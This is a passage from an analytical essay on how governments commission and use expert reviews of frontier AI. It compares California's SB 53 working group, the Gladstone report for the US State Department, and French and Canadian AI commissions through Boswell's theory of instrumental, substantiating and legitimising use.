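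Opponents then won a series of concessions, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists in its September analysis. Among other changes, the bill lost its requirement for independent audits and its protection for contractors, and its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) into law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

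The table sets the group's main recommendations beside the law and shows where each idea had appeared before.

| Recommendation | SB 53 as signed | In SB 1047 or earlier drafts of SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how developers manage risk | Large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | SB 1047 required safety protocols, with a redacted version for the public; added to SB 53 in July 2025 |
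| Disclose how developers secure their models | The framework must cover the security of unreleased models | SB 1047 required security safeguards; added to SB 53 in July |
| Disclose testing before release, including outsiders' access and independence | Large developers state how far outside evaluators took part | The July draft also required details of access, independence and restrictions |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors, on more than illegal conduct | Protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law | In SB 1047, and in SB 53 before the final report; the July draft also covered contractors |
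| Independent evaluation and a safe harbour for researchers | Large developers describe their use of outside evaluators; no compulsory audit and no safe harbour | SB 1047 required audits; an amendment in July would have required them from 2030 |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; the public may also report | SB 1047 also required developers to report incidents; added to SB 53 in July |
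| Use computing power only as a first filter, and keep thresholds easy to change | 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue; a state department recommends changes each year | SB 1047 used the same number of operations plus training cost; the July draft let the Attorney General change the definition |
| Disclose data sources and downstream impact | No provision | In neither bill, though a separate law of 2024 covers training data |

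### What the report can take credit for

The last column shows that the Legislature was not just enacting a policy the experts had worked out. Safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the figure of 10^26 operations were all in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed before the working group existed. The successor bill dropped the harshest parts of SB 1047, such as the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The group had not recommended those parts, but Newsom's veto is enough to explain their removal.

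Two passages in the July draft are much better evidence of influence. Bommasani and colleagues had written that the public needs to know how much time and access outside testers get before a model's release, whether the testers are independent, and whether the developer limits what they can disclose. The first passage required developers to publish those facts. The second required the Attorney General, when changing the definition of a large developer, to consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are the group's three standards for a threshold, in the same order. Wiener's staff are very unlikely to have arrived at both passages independently.

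Negotiations in September weakened both. According to the committee's summary of the later bill, large developers need only summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Attorney General lost the power to redefine who is covered, and the Department of Technology now makes recommendations to the Legislature instead. The committee had cited the report when it added audits to the bill, but negotiators removed them to meet objections. The report seems to have influenced the draft more than the law.

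The law arguably goes against the advice it cites on one point. The group warned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss small firms with powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Yet the committee presented a revenue threshold as a response to the group's doubts about computing power, and took the $100 million figure from a proposal by Anthropic. The contradiction is only partial, because Bommasani and colleagues accept exemptions for small businesses where the aim is to protect start-ups, which was the committee's stated reason. Still, it shows that a legislator can accept an expert's criticism but take the remedy from elsewhere.

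New York provides a rough comparison. By July 2025 both houses of its legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, required safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It went further than SB 53 on audits, and it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California's bill. No governor's working group preceded it. New York's legislators could have read the California draft or SB 1047, but the comparison still suggests that a bill of this general type did not need a commission. The working group did recommend the report on each new model, which the committee names as one of the main things that SB 53 had and the RAISE Act lacked.

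A US Senate vote may also explain the timing of the July amendments. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium could have made a stronger SB 53 pointless, so its removal gave Wiener good reason to expand his bill that month, even if the working group had been late.

The report may have mattered most in securing the Governor's signature. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and the report gave Wiener proposals that Newsom could hardly call uninformed. When Newsom signed, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) published a statement in which the report's three co-leads said the law "moves us towards" its principles. This cautious praise is about right. The report probably contributed some of the bill's details and made it easier to sign, but most of the main ideas were older. It is impossible to know whether Newsom would have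 signed a similar bill without the report. If he would have, the report's instrumental use was limited to details, most of which the Legislature later weakened.

The case also provides some evidence that reviews inform officials' understanding. The Assembly committee's analysis in July 2025 quotes the evidence dilemma and cites the page of the *International AI Safety Report* where it appears. It describes Newsom's veto as an attempt to address the dilemma, although he wrote his veto message four months before the report's first full edition came out. State officials were using one of the report's concepts to make sense of an earlier event, which is better evidence of conceptual use than the concept's appearance at the UN.

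### The Gladstone action plan

The second case began in November 2022, when the US State Department commissioned a review from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. The contract was worth about $250,000. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who ran the company, and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, spoke to more than 200 people in government, research and AI companies. They published the review, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024.

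They concluded that advanced AI posed urgent national security risks, both as a weapon and through loss of control, and that in the worst case it could threaten human extinction. Their central proposal was for Congress to outlaw training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would choose the limit, which they suggested might be just above the level used for the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would need the government's permission to train and release models above a lower threshold. Under their plan, the government would also urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The plan also called for tighter controls on AI chip exports and more money for safety research.

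The plan opens with a disclaimer that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and an official repeated this to CNN when the plan was published. Such disclaimers are routine for contracted research and do not show that officials disliked the findings. They do mean that the department had not committed itself to anything, whereas Newsom had committed himself before his experts began writing.

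Readers had reason to be wary of the method. The interviews gave the authors information they could not have found in published papers, including the private worries of people inside the leading laboratories. But many of those people spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell how typical they were or whether the authors had mostly talked to people who shared their concerns. Several laboratory employees estimated the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, with answers between 4% and 20%. The authors warned that these figures were informal and probably biased. No such event happened that year, which is evidence against the higher estimates but very little evidence against the lower ones.

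Jeremie Harris told CNN that the team's conclusions came from its unprecedented access to people in government and industry. That is a fair defence against the charge that outsiders were speculating, but readers still can't use it to check the evidence. A proposal to ban a whole category of research needs evidence that a sceptical member of Congress can examine.

Other objections were political. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told *Time* magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training. He noted that existing policy used computing thresholds to decide who faced extra requirements, and did not make anything above them illegal. President Biden's executive order had taken this approach five months earlier, in October 2023, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

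Allen was right. Congress has neither capped the computing power used for training nor created the agency, and the next president revoked the executive order. American controls on chip exports resemble part of the plan, but the government had introduced major restrictions in October 2022, before it commissioned the work. Its authors briefed many officials, and the plan may have affected internal discussions, but there is no public sign that it changed a decision.

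### Why one review had more effect

The two reviews differ most in whether their commissioner could act on the advice. Newsom could sign or veto any bill the Legislature sent him. The State Department can negotiate with other countries and has a say in export controls, but it cannot license AI developers in the United States or create a federal agency. Most of Gladstone's recommendations were for Congress, which had not asked for them. The plan failed the first of the four conditions because the department had no open decision of its own that the main proposals could settle.

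The timing also favoured California. The working group published a draft while the Legislature was sitting and a final version while SB 53 was still before the Assembly. Gladstone finished its report sixteen months after it was commissioned. By then, the White House had chosen its approach to computing thresholds.

California's report also had a ready user in Wiener, who had a live bill, experienced staff and a strong incentive to please the Governor. No member of Congress appears to have been in a similar position with Gladstone's plan. This advantage is hard to separate from political fit, since legislators are more willing to take up advice that can pass. Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure, which several developers already practised to some degree and which Anthropic was publicly advocating. Gladstone recommended making the industry's next generation of models illegal. Take-up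 therefore reflects how acceptable advice is at least as much as how good it is. Gladstone may have judged the danger correctly, in which case California's more modest proposal was inadequate.

How specific the recommendations were mattered less than advisers are often told. Gladstone's called for a named agency, legal limits and possible prison terms, while the California group offered principles and left the drafting to others. This approach may even have helped, because Wiener could take what suited him and call the result an implementation of the report. But the California passages most clearly reflected in the July draft were also among the report's most precise. Detail seems to help once somebody wants to use the advice, but does little before then.

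Two cases are not enough to establish which of these factors matters most, because California had nearly all the advantages at once. The reviews also went to different levels of government, one to a state and the other to a federal department, and came out more than a year apart, while evidence of risk was growing quickly. The cases do show that a large number of interviews and a detailed plan are not enough to get a government to act, and that a review can affect legislation even when most of its ideas are already in circulation. It would be more revealing to find a governor who commissioned expert advice, plainly disliked it, and still followed it.

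## Justifying decisions and signalling action

A government can gain from a review even if the findings don't change any decisions. A minister facing opposition can quote it, and a department whose competence is in doubt can point to the experts it has hired. Christina Boswell (2008) argued in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* that scholars had neglected these symbolic uses, and set out when to expect them.

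### Boswell's theory

An organisation can make substantiating use of a review only if the findings support its preferred policy, as when a minister reads out a paragraph to defend a bill. Legitimising use requires only that the organisation be seen to consult experts, which can strengthen its claim to money or to control over a policy area. A minister uses a review this way when she tells journalists only that the country's best scientists are studying the problem.

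Most theories of how officials use research assume that organisations pursue power or their official goals. Boswell assumes that they mainly want legitimacy, meaning that they want to meet other people's expectations of how a proper organisation behaves. An organisation that is unsure of its budget or its future has more reason to seek legitimacy. Boswell expects organisations that earn approval through results, as a hospital does by treating patients, to use research to improve those results. What she calls political organisations earn approval through what they say and decide, so they have more reason to display expertise if the people around them value it.

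Whether an organisation uses expert evidence to substantiate its position depends more on the dispute than on the organisation. There must be opponents to persuade, and they must accept expert evidence as a way to settle the matter. Where people disagree about values or interests, popular support usually matters more than expert evidence, and a study will persuade few of them.

| | Instrumental use | Legitimising use | Substantiating use |
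|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the organisation | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| How it earns approval | Results | Talk and decisions | Either |
| Policy area | The organisation recognises gaps in its knowledge | Others in the field recognise gaps in knowledge | People disagree about the policy but accept expert evidence as a way to settle it |

Insecurity appears in every column, so it doesn't distinguish the functions. The theory also doesn't depend on officials being cynical. Boswell points out that they may commission research out of habit, because that is what a responsible department does.

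Frontier AI meets most of the conditions for symbolic use. The ministries and institutes responsible for it are new, and their remits are unsettled. Nobody can observe the catastrophes their policies prevent, so voters and journalists tend to judge ministers by their announcements. The condition about expert evidence is only partly met. Experts can investigate whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but how much risk a country should accept for economic growth is not a factual question. A review that answers the first question may be quoted as if it had answered both.

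### Delay

Commissioning a review can also postpone a decision. While the experts work, a minister can answer any demand for action by saying that it would be irresponsible to act before they report. This justification does not depend on what the experts find, so delay is a form of legitimising use. Delay gives public pressure time to fade, or lets the minister leave the problem to a successor. However, the published findings may strengthen the demand that the minister hoped to escape.

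Boswell does not discuss this kind of delay, but she describes a similar tactic that scholars of the European Union call "softening up". When national governments block one of its proposals, the European Commission may put the proposal on hold and keep gathering evidence about the subject. Over time, the governments get used to discussing it. Boswell classes this as substantiating use because the process helps a policy that the Commission still wants. From outside, softening up can look identical to a delay meant to let demand for a policy weaken, but its aim is to let objections to the policy weaken.

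Critics can easily allege that a government commissioned a review to delay a decision, but this is hard to prove because an honest review also takes time. A review that delays a decision can also inform it. Governor Newsom announced California's working group on the day he vetoed SB 1047, which gave him an answer to critics of the veto, but he signed a related law a year later.

### The European Migration Network

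Boswell tested her theory on the European Migration Network, which the European Commission's department for justice and home affairs set up in 2002. The network's stated purpose was the instrumental one of supplying research and data to improve EU policy on immigration and asylum. She interviewed nine Commission and national officials involved in the network, collected questionnaires from ten of the department's officials, observed three of the network's meetings and read its documents.

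At first, the department had no clear idea what it wanted to learn. EU leaders had called for a network, and officials felt they had to provide one. One official told Boswell that the network's mandate was deliberately broad. Officials had firmer views on who should belong, and favoured independent, well-regarded researchers under a "scientific coordinator". Boswell reads this as a concern for scientific credentials, and therefore for legitimacy. But interior ministries wanted to keep control of information on such a sensitive subject, and most chose government officials as their representatives.

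The network's first major study, on how immigration affects European societies, was too ambitious. Its summary was so controversial that the Commission cancelled a launch planned for summer 2005 and published the study in March 2006, after substantial editing. Later studies were narrower and more closely connected to policy, but some came too late to help. One on reception systems for asylum seekers appeared in May 2006, when the relevant EU directive was already in force. Officials expected another, on voluntary return, to appear several months after national governments had discussed the issue.

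The officials who ran the network stressed its contribution to policy, yet few of their colleagues knew its studies. Staff who drafted proposals got their information from research institutes and conferences instead, and one said that nobody had ever really mentioned the network. The Commission paid for glossy brochures and sent the first reports to members of the European Parliament because it wanted to impress senior policymakers before negotiations in 2007 on the network's legal basis. Senior managers wanted studies that could strengthen the case for common European policies. The network therefore served different functions for different people in the same department, which is a reason to be careful with claims about what "the government" wants from a review.

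Boswell chose a case that favoured her theory. The department was insecure and remote from the effects of its policies, and immigration was highly contested. She calls the study a "plausibility probe" rather than a rigorous test. It shows that symbolic use can happen in an organisation that sincerely describes its research as useful, but not how often it does. Some of the evidence also has a more innocent explanation, since any new body still learning its job would be likely to have a vague mandate and produce late reports. The staff's ignorance of the studies shows that instrumental use had largely failed, not that nobody had intended it. The effort put into publicity is better evidence of a legitimising function.

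In *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, Boswell (2014) summarised her wider work on immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. She thought that much, and probably most, of the research officials used there served symbolic functions, but that this might be less true of more technical subjects. Frontier AI is both technical and contested, so her estimate may not apply to it.

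### The French AI commission

In September 2023 the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced a commission on AI to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a page from the French research data centre CASD. This aim assumed that France should try to lead in AI and left open how. The fifteen members met almost weekly with fifteen rapporteurs, who helped prepare the report. The commission gave it to President Macron on 13 March 2024.

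Several members of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission worked for AI companies. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of AI models, and Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised it. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral worked at Google DeepMind. Other members included a trade unionist, a law professor and researchers from public institutes. The commission's *AI* (2024) lists the members without their employers, so readers have to know or look up these affiliations.

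The French Artificial Intelligence Commission says its members served in a personal capacity, for their expertise, and reached their conclusions independently of the government and parliament. One objection is that some of their advice would benefit their employers. They proposed a €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for companies that rent computing power for research and development, and support for openly available AI, which both Mistral and Meta produced. But they also wanted tougher use of competition law against dominant technology companies, which was not in the interests of Google or Meta.

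The first part of the report is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". The members say people should not fear AI, although they call for vigilance. They recall that people once feared the speed of trains would blind passengers. They describe an existential threat to humanity as hypothetical and say it cannot be the "alpha and omega" of France's approach. They still recommend that France acquire the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it can anticipate new risks.

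Much of this was defensible on the evidence of the time. The members wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The interim *International AI Safety Report* came to a similar view two months later. The members' reassurance about extinction is weaker, because it concerns "today's AI" and the people who had raised the alarm were mostly worried about future systems. In a later section, the members do consider whether France should prepare for AI that is smarter than people. But they were careless with the best-known warning about such AI, which they seem to have confused with another. They describe a declaration that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but their footnote cites an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.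 The comparison comes from a separate statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published two months after the letter.

In November 2023, two months after it set up the commission, the French government joined Germany and Italy in publicly opposing binding rules in the EU's AI Act for developers of foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose AI models. The three governments preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Experts who played down catastrophic risk could have helped to defend that position, but the published report came too late to influence the negotiations. EU negotiators had agreed on binding rules in December, and the European Parliament approved the Act on the day Macron received the report.

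The report's contents also fit poorly with the explanation that the panel's job was to defend self-regulation. The panel accepted the Act's requirement for transparency about training data, though it wanted the requirement applied as simply as possible. It also proposed a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards.

The report was better suited to justifying public spending. The commission asked for €5 billion a year over five years and warned of a "historic downgrade" if France did nothing, which supported an ambition the government had announced before the commission started work. But according to France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), Macron announced the next phase of the country's AI strategy in February 2025, whereas the commission had wanted a new strategy by mid-2024. The government would probably have moved faster if it had needed only expert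 endorsement for a finished plan, although Borne's departure before the report appeared and a snap election that summer may also explain the delay.

Macron made the announcement at an AI summit in Paris. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing, lists Anne Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, as his special envoy for organising the event. He evidently valued her, but it could equally have been for her advice or for her prestige. Overall, the case for substantiating use is reasonable on investment and weak on the AI Act.

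### Canada's AI Strategy Task Force

Canada's government set a shorter timetable. On 26 September 2025 Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced a task force and a "30-day national sprint" to prepare a new AI strategy. Members would consult their networks in October and share their ideas in November. The Government of Canada (2025) named 26 people across eight themes, such as commercialisation, infrastructure and security. Only three worked on safe AI and public trust, including Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models. Frontier risk was a small part of the exercise, as it was in France.

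Solomon said that governments too often suffer from "committee-itis" and that a short timetable would avoid outdated policy, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*. He promised the strategy by the end of 2025, a year earlier than planned. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian Press, in an article carried by CKOM, that he liked the urgency but thought the membership leaned towards industry. The minister's spokesperson responded to such complaints by saying that members came from across the country and across sectors.

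Others rejected the whole process. More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA). They accused the government of claiming public legitimacy for "an outcome already decided" and refused to take part. They asked for a more representative task force, a less leading survey and an extension of the public consultation to 2 February 2026. They also planned a rival People's Consultation, which opened in January (BCCLA, *Civil society launches People’s Consultation on AI today*, 2026).

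The public record partly supports the accusation. In the announcement of the task force, Solomon said that the strategy would speed up the building of AI infrastructure and drive adoption across the economy. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary of the responses published by Solomon's department, ISED, reproduces the 26 questions put to the experts and the public. One is how Canada can get "more and stronger AI industrial champions", and another is where AI adoption has the greatest potential. Several concern risks and regulation, but none is about which uses of AI the country should refuse. The government had therefore chosen a direction before it heard from the experts or the public. It had not obviously chosen the taxes, laws and programmes it would use, so the experts could still have influenced those.

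The hurry achieved little. The department published the task force's reports in early February 2026, and the strategy followed on 4 June "after months of delay" (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). The extension the critics wanted would have added about three months to the consultation, but the strategy was more than five months late anyway. Solomon may have expected to meet his deadline, but its main effect was to signal urgency.

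The department used AI models, with human checks, to analyse the 32 reports from the task force's eventual 28 members. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, suspected that the department's summary hid disagreements, so he ran the reports through two other AI systems. Geist (2026) concluded that the official version had softened the experts' advice into an "illusion of consensus". Differences between AI summaries are weak evidence on their own, since a different prompt might have produced a different result. But Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the department, read the reports himself and found much more agreement on Canada's problems than on the solutions, according to BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report*.

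In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Geist's colleague Teresa Scassa noticed something similar in the public consultation's results. Respondents had repeatedly called for meaningful regulation, but the official conclusions described a consensus on audits, certification and AI literacy. She called this "rather convenient" for a government that was probably heading that way already. The conclusions also mention strict liability laws, so her criticism goes slightly too far, but the emphasis did change.

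*Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) described the strategy as "built on extensive national consultations". Some of its promises match expert advice. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Taylor Owen asked for online harms and privacy laws that would cover AI, and the strategy promised stronger privacy protection and an online safety regime that includes chatbots. But Owen was building on legislation that earlier governments had drafted, so the match does not show that he persuaded the government. The strategy gave few details of these laws. It added $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute and $700 million for a fund that helps companies pay for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026).

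Boswell's conditions help explain why the task force failed to win over its critics. Substantiating use requires opponents who accept expert evidence as a way to settle the dispute, but the signatories rejected both the choice of experts and the questions. The task force could still show businesses and other voters that the government was acting quickly. It probably had a largely legitimising function, though officials may well have found useful ideas in the reports.

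### Two identical reports

Reviews with identical contents can serve different functions. Suppose two governments receive identical expert reports recommending a law that would require developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents. The first government was undecided when it commissioned its review. It introduces the law because of the recommendation and would otherwise have dropped the idea. The second had already decided to introduce the law and commissioned its review to answer opponents. Its ministers quote the findings in parliament.

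The first report has had an instrumental use and the second a substantiating one. Readers could not tell this from the reports themselves, because the texts are identical. The findings also deserve equal confidence in both countries, since they rest on the same evidence and reasoning.

The date of the request does not determine the review's function either. Suppose the second government reads its report, finds an unexpected objection and abandons the law. It wanted support for its decision, but the review changed that decision, so the use was instrumental. Or suppose the first government never opens its report and introduces the law because of an opinion poll. Then the review had no instrumental use, even though the government requested it at the right time and for a good reason. If ministers mentioned the review only to show that they had consulted experts, its use was legitimising.

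A government that has already made up its mind is more likely to choose sympathetic experts and leave awkward questions out of the terms of reference, and both choices affect what the report says. The government's motives are a good reason to check the review more carefully, but they don't prove that its findings are wrong.

### Is symbolic use always an abuse?

The case against symbolic use is that it misleads people about why a government acted. When a minister attributes a decision to expert advice that came after it, voters may trust the decision more than they should. The experts also lend their names to a choice they had no part in, when they could have spent the time on a question that was still open. The Canadian signatories made a version of this argument when they declined to "participate in and validate" the consultation.

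This is a good argument against deception, but symbolic use isn't always deceptive. A government can say openly that it has decided on a policy and wants experts to examine the case for it. It owes the public reasons for its decisions, and evidence gathered after a decision can still be good. "Abuse" also suggests intent, which may be missing if officials commission a review out of habit.

A more ambitious reply is that symbolic use exposes a government's case to challenge. Opponents can read and dispute a study that a minister cites, whereas an appeal to values is hard to refute. The Canadian case offers some support for this. The department published all the task force's reports and the raw consultation data. Scassa, a critic of the process, pointed out that this openness had made Geist's analysis possible. The government had used its experts to support a claim of consensus, and outsiders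 could use the experts' own reports to dispute it.

The reply depends on full and prompt publication. If the department had released only its summary, Geist would have had little to compare it with. Critics also need the time and knowledge to read hundreds of pages, and their objections may come too late. Geist and Scassa published theirs months before the strategy appeared, yet the government still presented the strategy as the product of consultation and offered few details on regulation. Publication makes a weak case easier to challenge, but it doesn't oblige anyone to abandon that case.

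Commissioning a review purely for legitimacy is harder to defend in this way. A minister who says only that experts are at work has made no claim about AI that evidence could contradict. If the government commissions a review to delay a decision, critics can ask which decision and when the experts will report, but they have no findings to dispute until the report appears.

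## How to tell which function a review serves

Governments nearly always say they commission reviews to learn. The rules for the *International AI Safety Report*, published as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), begin with the aim of a "shared, science-based, up-to-date understanding" of advanced AI. Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports a similar explanation for the Gladstone report from a State Department official, who told him that the department constantly assesses how AI fits its goal of protecting American interests.

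A government's stated wish to learn from a review may be sincere, but it is little evidence of the review's function, because a government that only wanted support for a policy, or wanted to be seen doing something, would say much the same. Officials can also be sincere and mistaken, as those who ran the European Migration Network seem to have been about its usefulness.

A stated reason for a review is better evidence when it is specific enough to check. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could inform its decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Readers can compare that reason with what the bureau later decided. Ministers rarely admit that a review was for show, but such an admission would be even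 stronger evidence because they have little reason to make it falsely.

### Five indicators

Boswell and Alistair Hunter looked instead at how governments set up commissions and what they do with the results. They used five indicators: who sits on the commission, how much time and money it has, how independent it is of the government, how the government publicises it, and what happens to its findings. They call instrumental use "problem-solving". The table shows what to expect under each function.

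| Indicator | Instrumental (problem-solving) use | Substantiating use | Legitimising use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | People who know the problem, including some who may disagree with the commissioner | People whose known views suit the commissioner | Eminent people, or representatives of many groups |
| Time and resources | Enough to study the problem, with findings due before a decision | Enough to make a presentable case by the time the commissioner needs it | Enough to look serious, with a deadline unconnected to any decision |
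| Independence | Free to reach unwelcome conclusions, but in contact with the officials who need the advice | Narrow terms of reference or close supervision | Visibly free, since the commissioner has little at stake in the findings |
| Dissemination | Findings go mainly to the people who will decide | The commissioner publicises findings that support its position | The commissioner publicises the members and the launch more than the findings |
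| Take-up | Findings change a decision, sometimes in ways the commissioner did not expect | The commissioner adopts what it already wanted | Little or none |

Formal guarantees of independence are weaker evidence of a review's function than its terms of reference. A commissioner that wants only legitimacy can give its experts complete freedom, because it benefits whatever they conclude. A commissioner that needs a particular conclusion can't give them that freedom, but its opponents will dismiss the result if it is seen to interfere. It therefore has reason to guarantee independence formally and constrain the experts through the terms of reference.

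A review's composition, resources and independence are mostly settled before it has any findings, so they are evidence of what the commissioner hoped for. Evidence of what the commissioner did afterwards comes from the review's dissemination and take-up.

The scheme has no column for conceptual use, which matters for AI. A review that slowly changes how officials think would circulate widely without altering any particular decision, so in the table it would look much like a case of legitimising use.

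### Three British commissions

Hunter and Boswell applied the indicators to three British commissions on the integration of ethnic minorities and migrants, using documents and 16 interviews.

In the summer of 2001, riots involving young people from ethnic minorities broke out in Bradford, Burnley and Oldham in northern England. The government gave a review team under Ted Cantle, a senior figure in local government, three months to report. Several ministers already knew Cantle and trusted him to produce something usable. The terms of reference were narrow and even specified whom the team should consult. The team concluded that communities were living "parallel lives" and called for more emphasis on shared values. This suited ministers who were moving away from multiculturalism, and some scholars think the review served mainly to advance that change.

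The indicators so far suggest substantiating use, but the government's take-up of the proposals suggests that the review also had another function. The team made detailed proposals that drew on its members' experience of local government and went beyond what ministers had expected. The government funded joint lessons and sport between schools whose pupils had different backgrounds, and a 2006 law required schools to promote community cohesion. Hunter and Boswell concluded that the review had both functions. A minister told them that the government had not needed to supervise Cantle. This is some evidence that the review was independent, although ministers also have no need to interfere when they have chosen a chair they can rely on.

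The Commission on Integration and Cohesion followed the London bombings of July 2005. That September, the Home Office announced a commission on the role of religion. A reorganisation the following May moved the project to a new department, which changed the subject to how local areas could build cohesive communities. The commission reported in 2007. One commissioner recalled that nearly all the news coverage appeared the day before publication, and journalists had moved on by the time anyone could read the report. The government took eight months to respond in full. It then rejected the main proposal, a national agency for integration, after a feasibility study. It also let local councils make a funding decision that the commission had wanted settled nationally.

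Hunter and Boswell classed this as legitimising use and thought ministers had designed the commission to buy time. The slow start and poor take-up fit that view, but the feasibility study fits it less well, because a department that cared only about appearances had no need to find out whether the agency would work. The slow start may also have been due to the reorganisation, which can delay a project even when everyone involved takes it seriously.

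The Commission on the Future of Multi-Ethnic Britain is an awkward case because a think tank, the Runnymede Trust, set it up, but it had strong government backing. The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, presided at its launch in January 1998 and when it reported in October 2000. Its chair was Bhikhu Parekh, an eminent political philosopher, and its members included leading academics and people with experience in law, health, education and journalism. Hunter and Boswell thought this set-up was partly instrumental and partly legitimising.

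The report ran to 417 pages, but journalists focused on one passage, which described Britishness as having "racial connotations". The *Daily Telegraph* took this to mean "racist". Other papers followed, and Straw publicly distanced the government from the findings. Anyone counting the recommendations adopted that month would have found none. But the row kept the proposals in the news for a long time, and the government eventually carried out many of them. For example, the report proposed ceremonies to welcome new citizens, and ministers announced them in a 2002 white paper whose wording closely resembled Parekh's. Cantle's team had also recommended a clearer statement of allegiance by new citizens, so one could easily give Cantle all the credit.

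The indicators therefore disagreed in all three cases, and in two of them take-up didn't match the others. Take-up was better than the set-up of Cantle's review would suggest, and for Parekh it depended on the year. The study doesn't show how often the method gives the right answer, because nobody had a separate record of each commission's true function and Hunter and Boswell had to infer it largely from the indicators themselves. The interviews are a partial check, but they took place years later, and former ministers and commissioners have reputations to protect.

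### Scoring the AI reviews

The next table applies the indicators to four of the AI reviews. A cell lists two functions when the evidence fits both about equally well.

| Indicator | *International AI Safety Report* | California report | Gladstone report | French commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Instrumental or legitimising | Fits all three | Instrumental or substantiating | Mostly substantiating |
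| Time and resources | Legitimising, weakly; cost missing | Instrumental; cost missing | Instrumental | Instrumental or substantiating; cost missing |
| Independence | Instrumental or legitimising | Instrumental or legitimising; contacts with the Governor's staff missing | Instrumental | Substantiating, weakly; contacts with ministers missing |
| Dissemination | Legitimising | Legitimising at first, then instrumental | Instrumental, weakly | Missing |
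| Take-up | Missing | Instrumental on details, substantiating at the signing | Missing | Substantiating, weakly |

A review's composition is the weakest evidence of its function. Yoshua Bengio and the writers he appointed for the *International AI Safety Report* know the subject, which a commissioner with a real question would want. But the report also gains a great deal of prestige from an advisory panel with nominees from some thirty countries. Some governments took their nominations more seriously than others. Canada chose its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, while Australia still had no nominee when the UK government updated the list in July 2025. Substantiating use seems unlikely here, because one government would struggle to pack a panel that thirty others were helping to choose.

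The three leaders of California's review were prominent experts, and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill that Governor Newsom had just vetoed, so the choice of leaders fits every column. Gladstone AI had four employees and was little known, which counts against legitimising use. Its founders had been briefing officials on the dangers of AI since 2021, so the bureau knew roughly what the firm would say. Jeremie Harris, the chief executive, recalls in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the firm came across a team at the State Department which already recognised the importance of larger and more powerful models. That team may have wanted to learn more, or it may have wanted a document to persuade the rest of the department. The French commission's members from AI companies were likely to support the government's aim of national leadership, but the commission also included a trade unionist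 and academics, so the fit is imperfect.

The time and resources spent on a review can help show which function it serves. The Gladstone report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), is the only one of the four with a known price. It describes thirteen months of work, far more than a commissioner would need for show. California's experts published a draft within six months, while the Legislature was in session, which fits instrumental use. The French commission made a serious effort, meeting almost weekly, but a government might commission that much work either to design an investment programme or to defend one.

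The *International AI Safety Report* was timed around summits. The UK government planned one version for the second quarter of 2024 and another for the fourth, and no national decision depended on either. I count this as only weak evidence of a legitimising function, since a report with a conceptual function would have had the same timetable.

The *International AI Safety Report* has unusually clear rules on independence. The chair has the final say on the scope, the writers, and the wording. If the advisory panel can't agree, he decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in the text. But the secretariat advises him on whom to appoint and coordinates the edits after the panel comments, and the first two versions were Crown copyright. According to the UK government (2025), Britain agreed to supply the secretariat only until the report found a long-term international home,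 but most of the secretariat for the 2026 edition still came from a British institute. The rules also forbid policy recommendations, which makes the report less useful for arguing for or against a particular law.

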